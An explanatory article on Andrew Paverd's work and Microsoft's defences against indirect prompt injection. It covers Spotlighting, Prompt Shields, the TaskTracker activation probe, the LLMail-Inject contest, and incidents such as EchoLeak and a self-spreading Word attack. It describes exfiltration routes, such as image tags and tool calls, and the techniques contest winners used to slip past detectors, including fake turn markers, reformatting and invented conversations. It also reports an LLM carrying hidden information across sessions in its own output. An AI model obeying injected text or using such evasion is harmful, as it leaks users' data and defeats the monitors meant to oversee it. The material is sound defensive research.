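# Andrew Paverd on prompt injection and securing LLM applications at Microsoft

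## Who is Andrew Paverd, and how does Microsoft defend against indirect prompt injection?

Andrew Paverd is a computer security researcher and a principal research manager at the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which investigates reports of security flaws in Microsoft's products. Much of his recent work concerns indirect prompt injection, an attack on software built around large language models (LLMs). An attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and an LLM follows them when it reads that material while working for someone else. The problem has grown more serious as companies have connected LLMs to private email and files, and to tools that act on a user's behalf.

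### Career and earlier research

Paverd received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Oxford in 2016. According to his Microsoft staff profile, *Andrew Paverd*, his thesis examined how security hardware and remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another what software it is running, can improve privacy in communication systems. The work centred on what the University of Oxford's *Andrew Paverd* page calls a Trustworthy Remote Entity, a networked machine with one narrow job, such as processing household energy data, that users can check for themselves instead of trusting its operator blindly. He was then a research fellow in N. Asokan's Secure Systems Group at Aalto University in Finland, and worked with Gene Tsudik at the University of California, Irvine, as a Fulbright Cyber Security Scholar. He joined Microsoft in November 2018.

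Some of his earlier work at Microsoft dealt with a different kind of leak, in which a trained model reveals information about its training data. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), which has Paverd among its eight authors, expresses the many competing definitions of such leaks as games between a challenger and an adversary, a form borrowed from cryptography. In the game for membership inference, the adversary tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. The challenger draws a set of records, flips a fair coin to decide whether to add the record in question or a different one, trains a model on the result, and gives the adversary the model and the record in question. The adversary then guesses how the coin fell. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the adversary's advantage is defined as 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability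 of a correct guess; 0 means that the model revealed nothing, and 1 is a perfect attack. The paper defines similar games for four other risks: inferring a missing attribute of a record, reconstructing a whole record, inferring statistical properties of the training data, and telling apart two training sets that differ in one record (the threat behind the privacy standard known as differential privacy). For every ordered pair of the five risks, it establishes either that protection against the first implies protection against the second, or that in general it does not. For example, protection against the differential-privacy adversary extends to every risk except property inference. Protection against membership inference does not extend to reconstruction, because the reconstruction adversary already knows every other record in the training set and the membership adversary does not.

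### How the attack works

Developers train modern LLMs to follow instructions in ordinary language, so a user can set a task by typing a request, called the prompt. When the task involves outside material, the application combines the request and the material into one piece of text and sends it to the LLM.

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one of them comes from an attacker. The message contains a paragraph about an invoice, followed by a line in white text on a white background that tells the assistant to find the latest message about salaries and put its contents into a web address. The employee sees only the paragraph about the invoice. The LLM receives the whole message along with the employee's request, and it may act on the hidden line as though the employee had typed it. This differs from direct prompt injection, where the attacker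 is the person using the LLM.

Microsoft explained its view of the problem in *How Microsoft Defends Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, a July 2025 article on the MSRC blog. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) credits the article to Paverd, but the article uses "we" throughout and describes the work of many teams, so its positions are best read as the company's. According to the article, indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft. The technique also tops the 2025 list of risks to LLM applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

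The attack needs no special file format and can arrive in a plain text file, a shared document, or an image if the LLM accepts images. It can also arrive through a tool call, which is a request by the LLM for the surrounding software to do something, such as search a database or send an email. The software returns the result to the LLM as text, and an attacker who controls any of that text can use it to attack the LLM. Agents are LLMs that work through a task by making tool calls and reading the results, so they are exposed at every step.

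Microsoft groups the harms under two headings. The more widely reported is data exfiltration, meaning that a user's private data ends up with the attacker. The injected instructions first make the LLM find the data and then make it send the data out, and there are several ways to do the sending:

- The LLM writes an image tag whose address points to the attacker's server and has the stolen data encoded in it. The user's browser requests the image in order to display it, and the data leaves without a click.
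- The LLM writes an ordinary link of the same sort, which works only if the user clicks.
- The LLM makes a tool call that publishes the data directly, for instance by writing to a public code repository.
- The LLM makes or withholds a tool call whose effect the attacker can observe from outside. Each call leaks a single bit.

The other heading is unintended actions, where the damage depends on what the application can do. An assistant that can send email might send phishing links to the user's colleagues. Those messages would pass the standard checks for forged senders because they came from the user's account. An assistant that can run commands might run the attacker's commands, possibly with all the user's permissions.

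Under the "bug bar", MSRC's criteria for AI reports, a successful injection counts as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration or an unintended action. Influence on the output alone doesn't indicate a flaw, because any text in an LLM's input is there to influence the output. The rule is workable for sorting reports, but it is harder to apply when an injection only makes an answer wrong, since a wrong figure in a summary may be harmless or very expensive.

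### Why Microsoft expects some attacks to succeed

Microsoft calls the risk of indirect prompt injection inherent to modern LLMs and traces it to three of their properties. First, LLMs work from probabilities and apply no fixed rule about which words count as instructions. Second, they usually pick their output partly at random, so an attack that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next. Third, they accept the same instruction in many wordings and languages, which is much of their appeal but also makes it impossible to list every phrase to block. Huang and colleagues similarly call the flaw structural, because LLMs cannot perfectly separate instructions from data.

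Microsoft therefore divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out. A deterministic defence guarantees by design that a given kind of attack fails, even though the LLM inside the system remains unpredictable. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but it acknowledges that detecting injections deterministically is still an open research problem, so it layers the two kinds.

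| Layer | Technique | When it acts | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | System prompt | Before the LLM reads the outside text | Probabilistic |
| Prevention | Spotlighting | Before the LLM reads the outside text | Probabilistic |
| Detection | Prompt Shields | As the text arrives | Probabilistic |
| Limiting harm | Access controls | When the application fetches data | Deterministic |
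| Limiting harm | Blocked exfiltration routes | When output could carry data away | Deterministic |
| Limiting harm | User approval | Before an action takes effect | Depends on the user; Microsoft gives it no label |

### Prevention: system prompts and Spotlighting

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an application's developer places before the user's text. Microsoft gives developers system prompt templates that it says make injection attacks less likely. However, the LLM receives these instructions as text, just as it receives the attacker's, and could still follow the attacker's instead.

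Spotlighting, a Microsoft method, goes further by altering the outside text so that the LLM can tell it apart from the user's instructions. It has three modes. With delimiting, the application puts a randomised marker before and after the outside text. With datamarking, it inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between all the words, so that no part of it looks like normal prose. With encoding, it converts the text into a standard code such as base64, which the LLM can decode but which looks nothing like a user's request. In each mode, the application uses the system prompt to explain the marking and tell the LLM not to obey any instructions in the outside text.

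In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines and colleagues (2024) found that delimiters helped somewhat, datamarking helped considerably more, and encoding was the most effective mode. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, encoding cut the share of successful attacks to zero or nearly zero in summarising and question answering. The researchers warned that an attacker who learned the system prompt could defeat delimiting by inserting matching delimiters, which is presumably why Microsoft now randomises them. This would be an adaptive attack, one devised and revised by someone who knows which defence is in use. Good results against a fixed set of injections are weak evidence that a defence will withstand such an attack. Encoding also has a practical drawback, since the LLM has to decode the text correctly before it can do anything useful with it.

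Google's researchers tested a version of Spotlighting on their own model, Gemini, and reported the results in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of emails. The attacks became less effective, but the researchers attributed this mainly to the markers disrupting how the model splits text into tokens, the short chunks it processes. Microsoft presents Spotlighting as a way of showing the LLM where a piece of text came from, which should protect against almost any wording of an attack. But if the markers work largely by garbling certain phrases, an attacker can look for phrases that survive. The researchers also estimated that the method roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted part of the input, though that part is usually a small share of the whole.

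### Detection: Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields is a classifier, a separate model that inspects incoming text and flags prompt injections before they can influence the LLM's answer. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. The application then has to block the flagged text or take some other defensive step. Microsoft has also connected Prompt Shields to its Defender security products, so that a company's security staff can compare an alert with other signs of an intrusion.

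A classifier can miss attacks or flag harmless inputs. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Making the classifier stricter to raise recall generally raises the false positive rate too, and users will soon abandon an email assistant that refuses to read ordinary mail. Training the classifier on known techniques adds another weakness, because attackers can switch to new ones.

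### Limiting the harm

Because of these weaknesses, Microsoft assumes that some injections will get through and designs its systems to limit the harm they can do. Microsoft also advises developers in its technical guidance to treat indirect prompt injection as inevitable and design for containment. The MSRC article compares this approach to how operating systems handle memory errors. Programmers have never managed to remove all such errors, so operating systems include protections that stop attackers from exploiting those that remain.

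The first defence is to limit what the assistant can access. An injection is dangerous largely because the assistant has the same permissions as its user, so narrower permissions leave the attacker with less to steal. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office work, can attach sensitivity labels to files and stop Copilot from summarising those files. This protection is deterministic, because no wording in an email can change what the assistant is allowed to open. But it covers only labelled files, and it blocks the user's legitimate requests as well as the attacker's.

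Microsoft also blocks specific routes for exfiltrating data. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected instructions could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route outright, and it later took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Microsoft says its policy is to protect against the whole class of related attacks, not just the one reported. Even so, the guarantee covers only the routes Microsoft has identified.

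For the remaining risks, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and press send. Microsoft considers this very effective against both kinds of harm, but admits that it makes the product less convenient. How well it works depends on whether people read what they approve. Huang and colleagues, who examined seven AI tools used mostly by programmers, describe "click-fatigue" among users of the code editor Cursor. When an agent proposes a long run of edits, a user can miss a malicious command among them and run it by approving the whole batch.

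Microsoft also pointed to research that might lead to stronger defences. TaskTracker looks for injections in an LLM's internal activity. LLMail-Inject was a public contest to attack an email assistant, and Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) names Paverd among the contest's twelve organisers. FIDES and several published design patterns are meant to help developers build agents that withstand injections by design.

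### How the layers have fared in Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had already tested most of this scheme before Microsoft published it. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025, and Willison (2025) noted on 11 June that it had been fixed. The attack began with an email and required no click from the victim. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) recounts that the attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier, an expected kind of failure for a probabilistic layer. It also got past the filter for outside links because the link was written in an alternative form of Markdown, the simple notation that applications turn into formatted text. An image that loaded automatically could then carry the data out.

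The link filter's failure is the more instructive of the two. Such a filter is deterministic in the everyday sense that it behaves identically every time, but it offers a guarantee only if its rule covers every way of writing a link, and this one did not. As Willison describes it, data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three is enough to prevent the theft, but only if it is removed completely.

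Later flaws have followed a similar course. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* reported on CoSnitch, a chain of weaknesses found by the security company Varonis. Attackers could use malicious web addresses and content planted in Copilot's persistent memory to get around the assistant's safeguards and leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its own servers. Memory makes an injection harder to trace because the damage may come weeks later. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on an assistant's strong recommendation, having forgotten clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post weeks earlier. Microsoft says it keeps deploying new protections in Copilot and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occur.

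One flaw from July 2026 has been harder to fix. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the researcher Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could hijack Copilot and spread to other documents. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* that Copilot silently changes the contents of a report and copies the instructions into the finished file, which can then infect the next document made from it. Måløy had given MSRC the exact prompts and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing, and the two sides extended that period twice, to 144 days. Microsoft issued two fixes in that time, but neither closed the underlying flaw.

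Microsoft's layered defenses do not cover the Word attack well. Prevention and detection failed, since Copilot followed the hidden text. Blocking exfiltration routes does not help, because the attack can corrupt the report without sending any data out. Access controls help little when the user may open and edit every file involved, and a user who reviews the finished report has no particular reason to suspect one altered number or look for invisible text. The two incomplete fixes also fit poorly with MSRC's policy of addressing whole classes of attack.

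A scanner could at least look for hidden text in a file, but Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) showed in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* that an LLM can also carry information between sessions by encoding it in its output and recovering it when that output comes back as input.

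## Can an injected instruction be detected from inside the model?

TaskTracker detects injected instructions by measuring how a text changes an LLM's activations, the numbers the model computes internally at each layer as it processes the text, whereas Prompt Shields and similar classifiers examine only the text itself. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced TaskTracker in *Get my drift?*, which appeared in 2025 at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Paverd is one of the paper's six authors, five of them at Microsoft.

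### Task drift

A request to forward the latest invoice is ordinary if the user typed it, but the same words are an attack if they arrive in a stranger's email and the LLM obeys them. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore focus on where an instruction came from rather than whether it looks harmful. When outside text causes the LLM to depart from the user's task, they call it "task drift", and they count it as a security failure even if the injected instruction is harmless. They compare this to operating systems that let a region of memory hold data or run as code, but never both.

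Recognising an instruction is still hard, because ordinary documents are full of sentences that resemble one. The team decided to look at how the LLM reacts to the text instead of defining "instruction".

### Comparing activations before and after

TaskTracker takes two readings. For the first, the LLM processes only the user's task, such as a request to summarise an email. For the second, it processes the task together with the email. Both times the software wraps the input in a template ending with an unfinished sentence, "All requests that I am going to execute now are:", and records the activations at the last token before the LLM writes anything. The last token is a convenient place to look because its activations can draw on everything that came earlier in the input. The detector then subtracts one reading from the other:

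Δ = *A*(user's task + outside text) − *A*(user's task)

Here *A* is the list of activations at the last token in a chosen layer. A harmless email also changes the activations, so Δ is not zero for clean text, and the detector has to learn how that change differs from the one an injection produces. Subtracting the first reading gives the detector a baseline for each request, which matters because users can ask for anything.

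The simpler of the team's two detectors is a linear classifier, here logistic regression. It multiplies each number in Δ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*P*(poisoned) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·Δ + *b*))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples. A classifier like this, trained on a model's activations, is usually called a probe.

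The alternative is a triplet network, a small neural network that converts activations from several layers into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. It trains on sets of three inputs: a user's task alone, the same task with clean text, and a task with poisoned text. If *E* is the embedding, training tries to push the following quantity down to zero or below:

‖*E*(task) − *E*(clean)‖² − ‖*E*(task) − *E*(poisoned)‖² + 0.3

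In other words, clean text should stay closer to the task than poisoned text, by at least 0.3. In use, the detector measures the distance between the embeddings of its two readings and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. When the researchers computed the distance word by word, it tended to rise once an injected instruction began, so the method might eventually help locate an injection as well as detect it.

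The team also tried letting the LLM finish the sentence in the template and reading its answer. The models often gave generic replies, such as a promise to provide accurate information, or listed tasks that nobody had given them.

### Training without attacks

The team built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by combining existing collections. Most user tasks were questions about a passage, and the training passages came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia text. To poison a passage, the researchers inserted a sentence announcing an instruction, followed by the instruction itself, at the beginning, middle or end. The instructions injected for training were benign: trivia questions, language tasks such as translation, and everyday requests from a public collection.

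The test instructions deliberately included programming requests, malicious questions and jailbreaks, none of which appeared in training. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make an LLM break its safety rules. Some test users asked for two things at once, which no training user did. In training, poisoned passages were longer than clean ones, so a detector might have learned to measure length. The clean test passages therefore came from another collection with longer, multi-paragraph texts.

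The researchers ran the experiment on six open models, from Microsoft's Phi-3 with 3.8 billion parameters to Meta's Llama-3 with 70 billion.

### Results

The main measure is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives every input a score, and its operator chooses the threshold at which to raise an alarm. Each threshold gives a recall and a false positive rate, and the curve plots one against the other across all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

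The linear classifier scored at least 0.99 on all six models when it used activations from a suitable layer, but only 0.62 to 0.83 when it used activations from the first layer. The triplet network scored at least 0.98.

The team also compared the linear classifier, running on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, with Prompt Shields and with Prompt Guard, an open classifier from Meta. The second comparison used about 13,000 examples from a private Microsoft dataset, which included documents of over 10,000 tokens, several languages, encoded text, code and subtly worded injections.

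| Detector | AUC, main test set | AUC, private test set |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker after retraining | – | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

On the main test set, TaskTracker beat two classifiers that had trained on attacks, though it had not trained on any itself. On the private set, Prompt Shields, which had trained on similar data, did better until TaskTracker got the same training data. So TaskTracker transfers to new material better than Prompt Guard does, but it still benefits a good deal from training on examples of the kind of data it will face.

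One test examined what the detector had learned. In the poisoned passages, the injection told the LLM to answer a second question about the same passage. The clean passages contained the same questions as part of the prose, along the lines of "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France? The answer is Paris". Classifiers reading two early layers of the smaller Phi-3 did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.618 and 0.577. From the middle of the model onwards, the AUCs were 0.989 or higher. The later layers evidently carry information about whether a question is put to the LLM or merely mentioned, though the two sets also differed in their stock phrasing, and a classifier could have learned some of that difference.

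The distances were about the same whether or not the LLM went on to carry out the injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because detecting an injection is easier than predicting whether it will succeed. But it also means that an alarm is weak evidence that the LLM has drifted from its task. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five other ways of reading a model's internal state and found that some respond more strongly to injections that fail and others to injections that succeed.

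### From AUC to false alarms

A detector's AUC, even one of 0.99, is not enough to predict how many alarms a company will get. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 emails arrive and 10 of them are poisoned. A detector with 90% recall catches 9. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 5,000 harmless emails, more than 500 for each attack it catches. At a rate of 1%, it still raises about 1,000 false alarms. The rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 11,000 before false alarms no longer outnumbered caught attacks.

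A detector with 90% recall at a 5% false positive rate can still have an AUC of 0.99. The AUC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, and doesn't reflect how rare attacks are.

False alarms do less harm if a detector only decides which items get a slower second check. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, calculated how long this checking would take for probes that screen the results of tool calls. They assumed that 1% of results carried an attack, which is generous, and that each of these checks took one second. A conventionally trained probe at its default threshold flagged about 315,000 of every million results, which would take about 88 hours to check. A stricter threshold sharply reduced that time.

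### What else a probe can learn

Any classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its designers intended. In a standard test of injection probes, Kale and Vishwanath found that a simple formula using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 with no access to the model. TaskTracker is less exposed to this problem because its two readings share the same conversation and it was tested for length effects.

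False alarms on harmless instructions are a more serious worry. Kale and Vishwanath also tested sentences that are addressed to a human reader and ask nothing of the LLM, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which are common in ordinary email. The conventional probes flagged most of them, and training with carefully matched harmless examples cut the share flagged to about a third in familiar applications. TaskTracker's natural-question test did not cover this case, because its clean questions had been reworded so that they no longer asked anyone to do anything.

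Some instructions in outside text are useful. A grammar tool may return advice to simplify long sentences, and a writing assistant ought to take it. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes such instructions and retrained TaskTracker's method on it. Across eight kinds of application, the method wrongly flagged between 1% and 37% of harmless tool results and missed between 10% and 39% of attacks. The dispute is partly over whether outside text should ever act as an instruction. If it never should, flagging the grammar advice is correct. But agents often have to act on what they read, so that rule looks too strict for them to follow in practice.

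TaskTracker also raised more false alarms on long documents. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it flagged at most 5% of clean inputs on four collections of short texts, but 71% and 86% on two collections of long ones. Both retests come from teams presenting a rival detector, and a different threshold or more suitable training data might have helped. The results are still consistent with the drop on Microsoft's own private dataset, and an email assistant will certainly encounter long attachments.

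Other work suggests that activation-based detectors in general share this weakness. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on a pool of 18 datasets and obtained an AUC of 0.996 when the test examples came from those same datasets. When he held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. Fomin criticizes TaskTracker for holding out types of attack but not whole datasets. The criticism is only partly fair, because TaskTracker's malicious test instructions came from collections absent from training, although many of the surrounding passages came from SQuAD. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that reads screenshots. Their nearly perfect probe could not reliably tell a malicious banner from a banner of gibberish in the same place, but they had only 20 test cases for that comparison, too few for a general conclusion. *Building Production-Ready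 Probes For Gemini* (2026), which dealt with cyber misuse and not injections, also reports that probes usefully complement other classifiers but are difficult to make robust to new kinds of data.

Still, the signal is probably not entirely an artefact. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) tested a related detector on two versions of the same Llama model. Accuracy was 97% or higher on the version trained to follow instructions and 69% to 74% on the version without that training. If the detector were only picking up formatting or unusual words, the gap should have been much smaller. But Abdelnabi and colleagues say it remains unclear what the activations capture.

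### Access, cost and adaptive attackers

TaskTracker needs the LLM's activations, which are available to the model's provider and to companies that run an open model, but normally not to customers who use a commercial model over the internet. Providers can use the approach, and according to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products. The TaskTracker team suggests that others could run a second, smaller model purely for detection. That would lose some of the original appeal, because the detector would measure how the smaller model reacts rather than how the model under attack does.

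The method doesn't require retraining the LLM or generating text, but its template adds two passes through the model, a short one for the task and a longer one for the task with the outside text. Zou and colleagues measured about half a second per input for TaskTracker, compared with 0.03 seconds for their own probe. Much of this time may be avoidable, because an application that skipped the template could reuse activations it already computes. The linear classifier did just as well without the template on Mistral 7B, the only model the TaskTracker team tested that way.

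It is less clear how well the detector withstands adaptive attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried injections that claimed to be a step towards the user's task, and others that told the LLM to lie about its new instructions. Neither brought the distances near those of clean text. But the researchers wrote these injections by hand to test their own detector. They also noticed that long jailbreaks produced smaller distances on some models, which an attacker might exploit by padding an injection.

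Later automated attacks on other probes had mixed results. Zou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and to their probe, which still missed no more than 2% of injections. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a similar attack found a string of text that cut a probe's recall from 100% to 48% while the LLM still followed the injection. The successful evasion deserves more weight, because a failed attack may only mean that the search was too short. TaskTracker's designers did not claim it was immune, and they included it among the defences that outsiders could attack in the LLMail-Inject contest.

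## How well did the defences hold in the LLMail-Inject challenge?

TaskTracker's designers had tested it on existing collections of injections and on a few they wrote by hand. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, outsiders who knew how TaskTracker worked tried to beat it for prize money. They also took on Spotlighting, Prompt Shields and an LLM judge, a second LLM that reads incoming email and decides whether it contains an injection. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which Paverd co-authored, reports the results and releases the submissions as a dataset.

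### The contest

Each entrant played an attacker who could send one email to the user of a simulated assistant. The user then made an ordinary request, which the organisers had fixed in advance. The attacker won if the assistant responded by sending a message that the user had not asked for. Software could easily verify success by checking whether the LLM had called the email tool with the right recipient and text.

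| Level | User's request | Attacker's email | Message the attacker wanted sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the last 2 emails | Always included, in second place | A fixed word to a fixed address |
| 2 | Summarise the last 10 emails | Always included, in the middle | The same |
| 3 | A question about a named project | Included only if the search ranked it in the top 10 | The same |
| 4 | A question about the quarterly budget | Included only if the search ranked it in the top 10 | A profit forecast from another email |

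Each level offered a choice of two LLMs, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to rank instructions from developers and users above instructions in other text. Each LLM could be attacked under any of five defences, for a total of 40 targets across the levels: Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, the LLM judge, or all four at once.

Entrants could read public descriptions of every defence. After each attempt they learned whether the search had retrieved their email, whether a detector had flagged it, whether the LLM had called the tool, and whether the call had the right recipient and text. Failed attempts carried no penalty. The organisers withheld the system prompt, the exact name of the tool and the LLM's replies. Real attackers rarely get such precise feedback from a detector, but they may well see the replies. The winner of the first phase made this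 point in MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, noting that an attacker would first test attacks on their own account.

Phase 1 drew 621 people and offered $10,000 in prizes, including $4,000 that Microsoft set aside for the top team. The value of a target fell by 15% with each team that solved it, which encouraged entrants to work on the hardest ones. Phase 2 drew another 218 people, for a total of 839, and offered $6,000 for attacks on improved defences.

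### From submission to success

In Phase 1, 3,018 of 370,724 submissions succeeded (0.8%), and in Phase 2, 306 of 90,916 did (0.3%). In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) broke the attempts down by stage. In Phase 1, the search retrieved 97.7% of the emails, 50.6% escaped detection, and 11.1% made the LLM call the tool.

Few emails both evaded the detector and got the LLM to call the tool. The contest recorded tool calls whether or not a detector flagged the email. The LLM called the tool in about 34,000 of 183,000 detected attempts, or 19%, but in only 7,200 of 180,000 undetected ones, or 4%. An attacker who commands the assistant plainly is more likely to get the tool call than one who uses softer wording, but also more likely to get caught.

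The raw gap probably exaggerates this trade-off. Some of the undetected emails were harmless probes that entrants sent to see how a detector would react. Every retrieved attempt against Spotlighting also counts as undetected because Spotlighting raises no alarms, though it makes the LLM less likely to obey injected instructions.

### Why 0.8% understates the risk

The 0.8% is a rate per email, and an attacker can send many emails. If every attempt had an independent 0.8% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. The attempts were not independent, however, because entrants learned from their failures. The harmless probes also lower the rate. Once an email works, the attacker can send it to other people who use the same assistant.

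The share of teams that eventually beat a target, among those that tried, is more informative. On Level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, where the attacker had to steal data, it looked like this:

| Defence | Share of attempting teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 0.600 |
| Spotlighting | 0.529 |
| TaskTracker | 0.440 |
| LLM judge | 0.318 |
| All combined | 0.166 |

Combining the defences helped a good deal, but one team in six still got through. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because teams chose their own targets and those that attacked the combined defences may have been stronger than average.

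Teams also needed many attempts to beat a detector, averaging 89 against Prompt Shields, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the LLM judge before their first success. A victim might notice so many failed attacks, but an attacker with an account on the same service could test attacks privately and send the victim only the one that worked.

### Running the detectors again

After the contest, the team ran each detector on all the submissions that had made the LLM call the tool, regardless of which defence each had targeted. Prompt Shields, the text-based classifier, caught 60% to 68% of them, and the LLM judge caught 99.4%. TaskTracker improved considerably when it used the activations of newer LLMs.

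The team also combined defences, counting an attack as detected if any one of them flagged it. On the Phase 1 attacks, Prompt Shields and two versions of TaskTracker together had a recall of 0.956. Adding the judge raised it to 0.998.

The combined defences reached a recall of 0.998, even though one team in six beat the full stack, because most of the attacks in the pool were aimed at a single defence. Someone writing an email to get past Prompt Shields had no reason to evade the judge as well, so the judge could catch it easily. The pool also contains many blunt attacks, because those most often trigger the tool. The figure is therefore a good estimate only for attackers who don't know the defences are combined.

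Combining detectors also adds up their false alarms. The organisers had tuned each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test inputs, but the full combination flagged 10% of real business emails from the Enron archive.

### Phase 2: the defenders respond

For Phase 2 the organisers kept only Levels 1 and 2 and rebuilt the defences using what they had learned. They stripped out special tokens, updated Prompt Shields, based TaskTracker on newer LLMs, and told the assistant more firmly to ignore instructions in emails. They also gave an LLM the attacks that the judge had missed and had it rewrite the judge's prompt. The new prompt included an instruction to flag anything doubtful, which presumably increases false alarms.

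The most original addition was a blocklist that covers paraphrases of known attacks as well as exact copies. An ordinary blocklist of this kind converts sentences into lists of numbers, measures how far a new sentence lies from each blocked one, and applies the same cut-off everywhere. The organisers instead calculated a cut-off for each blocked sentence *s*. They had software generate *k* paraphrases of it, measured the distance *d* from *s* to each one, and set

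θ(*s*) = the ⌈(1 − α)(*k* + 1)⌉/*k* quantile of the *k* distances

If α is 0.05, the list should block about 95% of the paraphrases the same software would produce. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that a person rewords in some other way.

No team beat the full set of defences in Phase 2 when the assistant used GPT-4o-mini. A leaderboard screenshot in the paper shows that three teams beat the full set on Level 1 when the assistant used Phi-3. When Prompt Shields was the only defence on that level, 23 teams succeeded against Phi-3 and 6 against GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of LLM mattered about as much as some of the defences.

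The phases differ in too many ways to credit the improved defences for the fall from 0.8% to 0.3%. Phase 2 dropped the levels that required retrieval, had fewer entrants and paid less. It also blocked the attacks that entrants already knew worked.

### How the winners got through

The top two entrants in Phase 1 each solved 36 of the 40 targets, and the next two solved 35. One of the four was a five-person team from the security company Trend Micro, and the other three were individuals. The overall winner told MSRC that building up short prompts step by step worked better than starting with long, elaborate ones.

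Many leading entrants inserted the markers that software uses to separate one speaker's turn from the next, so that part of the email looked like a new request from the user. When detectors caught this, some switched to HTML-like formatting, other languages or scrambled characters. Others added invented conversations or progress reports that made the unwanted message look like a natural part of the summary. On the retrieval levels, entrants could put the search keywords in the subject line.

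Direct instructions often worked on Phi-3, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini usually required an email that seemed to fit the user's task. Some successful emails contained no explicit command. One entrant beat a Phi-3 target by submitting the contest website's description of the level. Such text is hard to catch for any detector that looks for instructions, because it only states what the attacker wants.

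### What the organisers concluded

The main lesson Abdelnabi and colleagues drew from cases like that one was that a classifier seeing only the text lacks the context to tell an attack from an ordinary business request. The judge may have done so well because its prompt explained what the assistant was for, but it was also the most expensive defence because it required running a second LLM on every email.

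GPT-4o-mini was easier to attack when its input contained more emails. The organisers suspect that long inputs also dilute the signal TaskTracker relies on, which would fit the false alarms that later tests found on long documents.

The organisers acknowledge limits in the data. Every attacker had essentially the same goal, to make the assistant send one particular message, so the organisers advise against training a detector directly on the submissions. An LLM produced many of the labels for whether an email was really an attack. It was right in 198 of the 200 cases the team checked by hand, but that is a small sample of the about 130,000 labelled prompts. Phi-3 sometimes responded differently to the same email, and it worked so poorly with Spotlighting that the team left that pairing out of its analysis.

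*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Paverd co-wrote, sorts injections by nine properties, such as whether the attack depends on a condition or tries to alter the assistant's memory. By that measure, the 208,095 unique prompts in LLMail-Inject cover only four attack configurations, one for each level. That count is perhaps a little harsh, since it ignores differences in wording, which the contest was best at producing. But a defence could do well on all 208,095 prompts without being tested against an attack on memory.

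### What others did with the data

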